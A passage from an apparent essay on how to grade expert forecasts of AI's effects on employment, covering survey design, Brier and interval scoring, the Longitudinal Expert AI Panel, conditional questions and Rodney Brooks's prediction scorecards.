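Forecasts for the whole economy have a statistical advantage over forecasts for one occupation, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose an economy has 100 occupations of equal size, and a forecaster is typically wrong about each by 20%. If the errors are unrelated, the forecast for total employment will typically be wrong by 20% ÷ √100, or 2%.

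Forecasts of combined employment across many occupations did better than forecasts for particular occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections were almost exact for 27 supposedly threatened occupations taken together but badly wrong about surgeons. In the canvassing, six claims about the number of jobs in particular occupations averaged 0.67 points, while half the respondents got total employment right with a one-word answer.

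The errors cancel out only when they are unrelated. A recession, or an AI system that could do most office work, would push many occupations in the same direction at once, so the whole-economy forecast would fail just when people most needed it. Even in ordinary times, it is less useful than forecasts for particular occupations. Knowing that total employment would rise didn't help a bank teller in 2014. The teller could have used Mike Osswald's warning that there would be fewer tellers, even though Osswald was wrong about truck drivers.

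### "Never" and "always"

A claim that something will never happen can't be confirmed by a deadline, though it can be disproved at any time. Rob Atkinson's statement that automation "never will" lead to fewer jobs had not been disproved by the end of 2025, but neither had the much weaker statement that it wouldn't do so by 2025. Atkinson's stronger claim therefore gets no extra credit, and it could still be proved wrong in any later year.

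Claims about what machines can't do scored poorly. Pamela Rutledge's list of human abilities, which included problem-solving and creativity, scored zero. An anonymous respondent who wrote that creative work would stay human "for the time being" did better, because the phrase limited the claim in time. The difference fits Tetlock's finding that "hedgehogs", experts who rely on one big idea, forecast less accurately and often called things "impossible".

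AI researchers have made the same mistake by predicting dates that were too late, rather than saying "never". Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a great open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, found by its AI agents. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

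Forecasts that relied on "always" did better when they described a trend, since trends usually continue. Templeton thought new jobs would outpace losses because "it always has", and the number of jobs did grow. But "always" doesn't explain why a trend exists or what would end it, so a forecast based on it gives no warning when conditions change.

### Right for the wrong reason

Someone who doubted everything about AI in 2013 would have been right about self-driving cars but wrong about language technology. One business school professor, or possibly two (the answers are anonymous), doubted that self-driving cars would come into use and thought IBM's Watson was too specialised for other work. The remark about Watson was fair, since the product never became the all-purpose adviser IBM had advertised. But the remark was a badly misleading guide to AI more broadly, because general-purpose language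 models arrived within ten years.

Grading the car forecast alone would make the professor look well informed. We can test the reasoning behind it by applying it to a second subject. The view that "AI is always oversold" implies slow progress everywhere, which was right for cars but wrong for conversation. Henning Schulzrinne's reason, that robots do best in places built to suit them, held for both warehouses and cars. It implies little about chatbots, but nothing that turned out to be wrong.

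Even when a forecast is correct, acting on the wrong reason behind it can waste money. A city that shared Carol Wolinsky's belief that self-driving cars needed special roads might have paid to build those roads.

A failed forecast can have a sound reason behind it. Stowe Boyd, for example, argued that one shared driverless car could replace several private ones. A grader who records only the forecast's score of zero would lose an argument that may still prove useful, so it makes sense to grade reasons separately wherever there is evidence to test them.

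## How to ask experts about AI's effects so that the answers can be scored

The 2014 forecasts are hard to grade mostly because the questions left key terms undefined and didn't ask for probabilities. Forecasters in other fields can be just as vague. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks from banks, political-risk firms and other institutions. Only 16% named the event that later moved markets, and only three forecasts covered how it would affect an investor's portfolio. Mouynes gives "AI is a risk" as an example of an empty warning, which has no odds or deadline and so can never be wrong.

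### A procedure for a new survey

A survey that avoids these problems needs more work before it opens:

1. Choose respondents who know the subject, and record what each of them knows about.
2. Ask about capability, adoption and effect in separate questions.
3. Name the data source that will settle each question, and say who decides if it disappears.
4. Ask for a probability, or for a range if the answer is a number.
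5. Offer "don't know" as an answer.
6. Ask for written reasons and keep them with the forecasts.
7. Include questions whose answers arrive within a year or two.
8. Publish the answers in a file that other people can grade.

A better form than Pew and Elon's would ask respondents about their experience with each subject, such as whether they have built robots, studied labour markets or worked in a care home. Graders could then compare how people who know about wages and people who don't answered the questions about wages.

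Asking about each kind of claim separately matters because the same person can be good at forecasting one kind and bad at another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, which the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo's technical forecasts held up, but his political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

A "don't know" option would have suited John Markoff, who wanted to answer "too hard to predict". Graders shouldn't convert a "don't know" to 50%, which is a definite forecast. They should compare two people only on the questions both answered, or anyone could improve their average by skipping the hard ones. This matters for surveys such as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, in which every question is optional.

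Forecasters' written reasons help to explain their errors. In the survey about 2025, forecasters badly underestimated AI's scores on Cybench, a set of computer security contests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* traces this partly to a belief that laboratories would be reluctant to publish high scores, because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. Those respondents were forecasting what laboratories would publish as well as what AI could do, and their numbers alone would not have shown this.

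Publishing only a summary of the survey isn't enough. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a blog post about one survey gave a very different impression from the full report. Respondents who want to stay anonymous can use a permanent code number, so that graders can still track their record across surveys.

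### The jobs question, rewritten

If Pew and Elon had followed this procedure in December 2013, they could have replaced their jobs question with six linked questions about self-driving vehicles in the United States. A full survey would also need a similar set for office software, but one set is enough to show the method.

| | Question | Kind | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many industrial robots will companies install in 2014? | Adoption, with an early answer | The International Federation of Robotics' first published count |
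| 2 | Will the public be able to pay for rides on ordinary roads in cars with nobody at the wheel by 31 December 2025? | Capability | The operator's terms of service and state permits |
| 3 | Will such cars make up at least 1% of cars and light trucks on that date? | Adoption | Operators' fleet figures and vehicle registrations |
| 4 | Will there be fewer heavy truck drivers in 2024 than in 2014, (a) if at least 1% of heavy trucks run with nobody on board by the end of 2024, and (b) if fewer do? | Effect, conditional | The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections programme |
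| 5 | How many jobs will be on employers' payrolls in December 2025? | Effect, total | The Bureau's first figure after its annual revision |
| 6 | Early in 2026, will at least half of a named panel of labour economists who give an opinion say that AI and robots have displaced more jobs than they created since 2014? | Effect, cause | The panel's vote |

The rule for question 5 has to mention the annual revision because the revision can change the figure considerably. Question 4 has two branches so that one of them always applies. If it covered only the case where driverless trucks were common, nobody would get a score unless the trucks became common.

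Suppose one respondent, Ada, expects powerful machines and plenty of new work, while another, Ben, expects weak machines and little change. Both would have answered "no" on Pew's form and been right about the number of jobs. For questions 1 and 5, each gives a range they think has a 50% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Ada | Ben | Outcome | Ada's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
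| 1 (thousands) | 24–32 | 20–23 | 26 | 8 | 15 |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 70% | 5% | No | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 4a | 60% | 80% | Condition not met | None | None |
| 4b | 20% | 10% | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 (millions) | 145–160 | 140–148 | 158.5 | 15 | 50 |
| 6 | 25% | Don't know | No panel voted | None | None |

The scores for probabilities are Brier scores, and lower is better throughout. For a 50% range, the usual score is

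score = width of the range + 4 × distance by which the outcome missed it

Ben's payroll range was 8 million wide and missed by 10.5 million, so it scores 8 + (4 × 10.5), or 50. Multiplying the miss by 4 gives experts a reason to report their honest 50% range. Raising the top of a range by one unit always adds one point to the score, but removes four if the outcome is higher still. Raising it is therefore worthwhile only while the chance of a higher outcome is above 25%, and the top of an honest 50% range should be at the point where that chance is exactly 25%.

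Ada and Ben have average scores of 0.18 and 0.17 on the three probability questions that have outcomes, so they were about equally accurate. But Ada was right that the cars would work and wrong about how fast they would spread, while Ben was wrong about whether they would work and right about the spread. Ben also expected driverless trucks to hurt drivers more than Ada did, if the trucks became common. We can't yet test that disagreement because driverless trucks haven't become common.

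Good questions about 2025 are easy to write after the fact. In 2013 nobody knew that 1% would be an informative threshold, so a real survey should ask for the share itself or use several thresholds. Question 6 works only if somebody agrees beforehand to pay for the panel.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has used many of these methods since June 2025 in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that it plans to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three rounds. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

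Murphy and colleagues picked the experts from lists of people such as much-cited authors, conference speakers and staff at leading companies. Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on these lists completed a survey, less than half the response rate for Pew's jobs question. Unlike Pew, they could check which groups were less likely to reply. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who replied. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who replied. Giving some respondents more weight to correct for this made little difference to the results, but weighting can't correct for things nobody recorded, such as how exciting people find AI.

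Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey. The questions cover AI's inputs (such as money and electricity), capabilities, adoption and effects, as well as broad scenarios.

One question is what percentage of American ride-hailing trips will be in self-driving cars in 2027 and 2030. Its wording includes a definition of the cars, a current estimate of 0.27%, and the source for the answer, which is ride-hailing companies' reports. If those aren't good enough, at least three outside specialists will help the institute decide. The median expert said 20% by 2030. Waymo's 400,000 rides a week at the end of 2025 would be about 0.4% of the total trips the institute assumed, so the share would have to grow almost fiftyfold in five years to reach 20%.

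The median expert also expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. Respondents had seen an estimate of 2% for the current share, which the researchers who produced it later revised to about 4%. The forecast was therefore nine times the figure respondents saw, but little more than four times the revised one. If they had seen the higher figure, they might well have given a higher forecast.

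LEAP also shows how sure people are, because for most numerical questions it asks for a low, middle and high estimate. The total spread then has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

Across the questions that allowed this calculation, personal uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between people for 51%.

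LEAP's question about how much employment will change in white-collar, blue-collar and service occupations is one of its weaker ones. Six occupations represent all white-collar work: financial managers, human resources specialists, architects, lawyers, public relations specialists and software developers. None of these is a clerical job, so bookkeepers and secretaries could lose their jobs in large numbers without affecting the result. The result is also a headcount, so it wouldn't show what caused any change.

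Two other questions went wrong because of their wording. Murphy and colleagues dropped one about AI in schools because too many people misread it. The other described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, and asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose "rapid" as the best match in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the report's first version presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

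The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the probability of a scenario differs from the share of the panel you expect to choose it. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, you expect 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, you expect 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share you expect is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, rather than 20%. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

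The institute corrected its wording but defended asking about the panel's opinion, because it needs something it can score. Experts in 2030 may still disagree about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone will be able to count their votes. titotal suggested first asking for people's own beliefs, then adding scorable questions about the panel. This is a good solution, and it takes each respondent only a minute or two.

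### The panel's 2026 updates

In April and May 2026, the panel survey repeated a question for the first time. The question, first asked in 2025, was how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 of the century and 9 of the millennium. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages include only people who answered both times, so a change in who answered can't explain the rise.

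The same survey also asked a question that could be scored much sooner. The research group METR measures how long a software task can be, in human expert time, before AI's success rate drops below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. This gave respondents who had expected slow progress a reason to reconsider almost immediately.

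A question with a distant deadline can be answered early. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI agents did so in September 2026. A forecast of 60% gets a Brier score of 0.16, while the quarter of experts who said less than 30% get scores above 0.49.

### Conditional questions

Conditional questions can show how experts' forecasts depend on the pace of AI progress. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, and asked how likely each was and what would happen to the American economy in each case. Overall, economists expected annual growth of about 2.5% in the late 2040s. If progress was rapid, they expected growth of 3.5%, and thought the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from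 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI.

The experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about whether such AI would arrive. The Pew canvassing could not have shown this, because it combined both questions into one.

Linked questions also let researchers catch contradictions. Suppose Ada gives driverless trucks a 50% chance of reaching the 1% threshold. The overall chance of fewer truck drivers should then be 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%, or 40%. If she had separately given an overall chance of 70%, her answers would contradict each other, because the overall chance must be between 20% and 60%. Karger and colleagues ran such checks and let people revise their answers.

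The survey took respondents about eight hours each. Experts were paid $100 an hour, but only 3% of those contacted finished it. Economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance. If that estimate is right, their forecasts for that scenario, which are the most interesting ones, will probably never be scored.

A conditional forecast also differs from a forecast of cause and effect. Freight companies might buy driverless trucks because they can't find enough drivers. Widespread adoption would then coincide with a falling number of drivers, even if the trucks displaced nobody. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses a similar problem, in which a bad economy can decide an election and then continue after it.

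One remedy is to add the other likely causes, such as wages and the amount of freight, to the condition. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast but feasible for an AI. It isn't clear how well this works. AI systems the institute tested about a year earlier did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, the institute's researchers are now using a strategy game, *Freeciv*, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

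A survey can also ask experts to predict what a named study will find. The answer to LEAP's question about working hours will come from a future edition of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis survey, or a similar one. A jobs survey could ask how large a shortfall in young people's employment Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data will show in June 2028. The study might be wrong about the cause, but the forecasts could still be scored against its figure.

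### Overconfidence and public records

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini has published questions about AI that readers answer by giving a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. These are a simple test of overconfidence. A well-calibrated person who answers 20 of them should miss about two and, if the questions are unrelated, has only about a 1% chance of missing six or more. But questions about AI usually are related, because a single breakthrough can push many answers outside their ranges at once. Researchers should therefore ask about a mix of subjects before concluding that anyone is overconfident.

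On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba, published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel, and promised to review them every year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is the seventh review. A fixed review date makes the failures hard to forget. Mouynes notes that last year's financial outlooks, by contrast, tend to disappear when the new ones come out.

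Brooks often predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year, and it counts as right even if the event never happens. Some of these predictions were still risky. Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. On a plain reading, Waymo had proved this wrong by 2025. Brooks grades his own predictions, so it helps that readers can compare his verdicts with the original wording.

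### Elon's questions about 2035

Elon University has kept closer to its old format. For *Being Human in 2035*, published in April 2025, Janna Anderson and Lee Rainie canvassed about 300 experts on how AI would change people over the next decade. Sixty-one percent expected the change to be at least "deep and meaningful". Respondents also judged whether the effects on 12 human traits would be mostly good or mostly bad, and they were pessimistic about nine, including people's capacity and willingness to think deeply about complex ideas.

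This prediction fails the clairvoyance test. It doesn't specify which people it covers, or whether a person who thinks deeply about fewer subjects has changed for the worse. People's capacity and willingness to think deeply could also move in opposite directions. Even if both had declined, the clairvoyant would need to know what people would have been like without AI.

One checkable version is that Americans will spend less time per day reading for pleasure in 2035 than in 2024, according to the American Time Use Survey. This has a subject, a threshold, a date and a source. But reading time is a rather poor measure of deep thought, because people can read undemanding books or think hard about a podcast. A reasoning test given to similar samples in both years would be better but much more expensive. Neither measure would show that AI caused the change.

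### The case for open questions

A survey made up only of precise questions can miss the most important development of the period. If Pew and Elon had asked 20 precise questions in 2013, they would probably have asked about self-driving cars, delivery drones and IBM's Watson, but not about a program that could write essays and computer code. An open question at least allowed an anonymous engineer to say that AI would take people by surprise.

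The best approach is to ask open questions first and use the answers to write precise ones. LEAP first asked panellists to describe AI's main weaknesses in their own words. In the next round it listed the common answers, such as inaccuracy and poor long-term memory, and asked what share of the panel would still consider each one serious in 2030. Precise questions can also cover broader subjects. In 2026 the panel gave forecasts about happiness as well as health and wealth, as the title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* suggests.

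The institute has also developed a method called conditional trees, in which experts look for early events that would change their minds about a distant outcome. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that fewer than 70% of Americans aged 25 to 54 will have jobs in 2040, and is considering two questions about 2028.

| Event by 2028 | Chance of the event | Chance of the 2040 outcome if it happens | If it doesn't |
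|---|---|---|---|
| AI gets full marks on a certain test | 50% | 22% | 18% |
| Large companies halve their customer service staff | 25% | 50% | 10% |

Both rows are consistent with an overall probability of 20%. Learning whether the first event happened would hardly change the expert's forecast, so we would learn little about jobs from even a precise question about it. We can measure this by how much knowing the answer would improve the expert's expected Brier score for 2040. The improvement is the average squared change in the expert's probability. For the test it is 0.02², or 0.0004. For customer service it is 0.25 × 0.3² + 0.75 × 0.1², or 0.03, which is 75 times as much. The method still depends on experts thinking of the right events, and nobody in 2013 was likely to propose one about chatbots.

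Distant deadlines also discourage effort, since few people will work hard on a forecast now for a prize in 2040. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters predict one another's judgements, so organisers can pay for accuracy as soon as all the answers are in. But a forecaster who disagrees with everyone else, and is right, may earn more by predicting the common view. Organisers should therefore also ask for people's own forecasts and keep them to score when the outcome is known.

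Another option is to rely on the people who do best on short-range questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review ways to identify skilled forecasters before results are in, such as looking at their behavior and comparing their answers with other people's. It isn't clear how much this helps with distant questions, because short-term accuracy and long-term views were only weakly related in the institute's 2022 tournament. Murphy and colleagues plan to look for such a relationship among LEAP's experts, whose forecasts run from the end of 2025 to 2040 and beyond.
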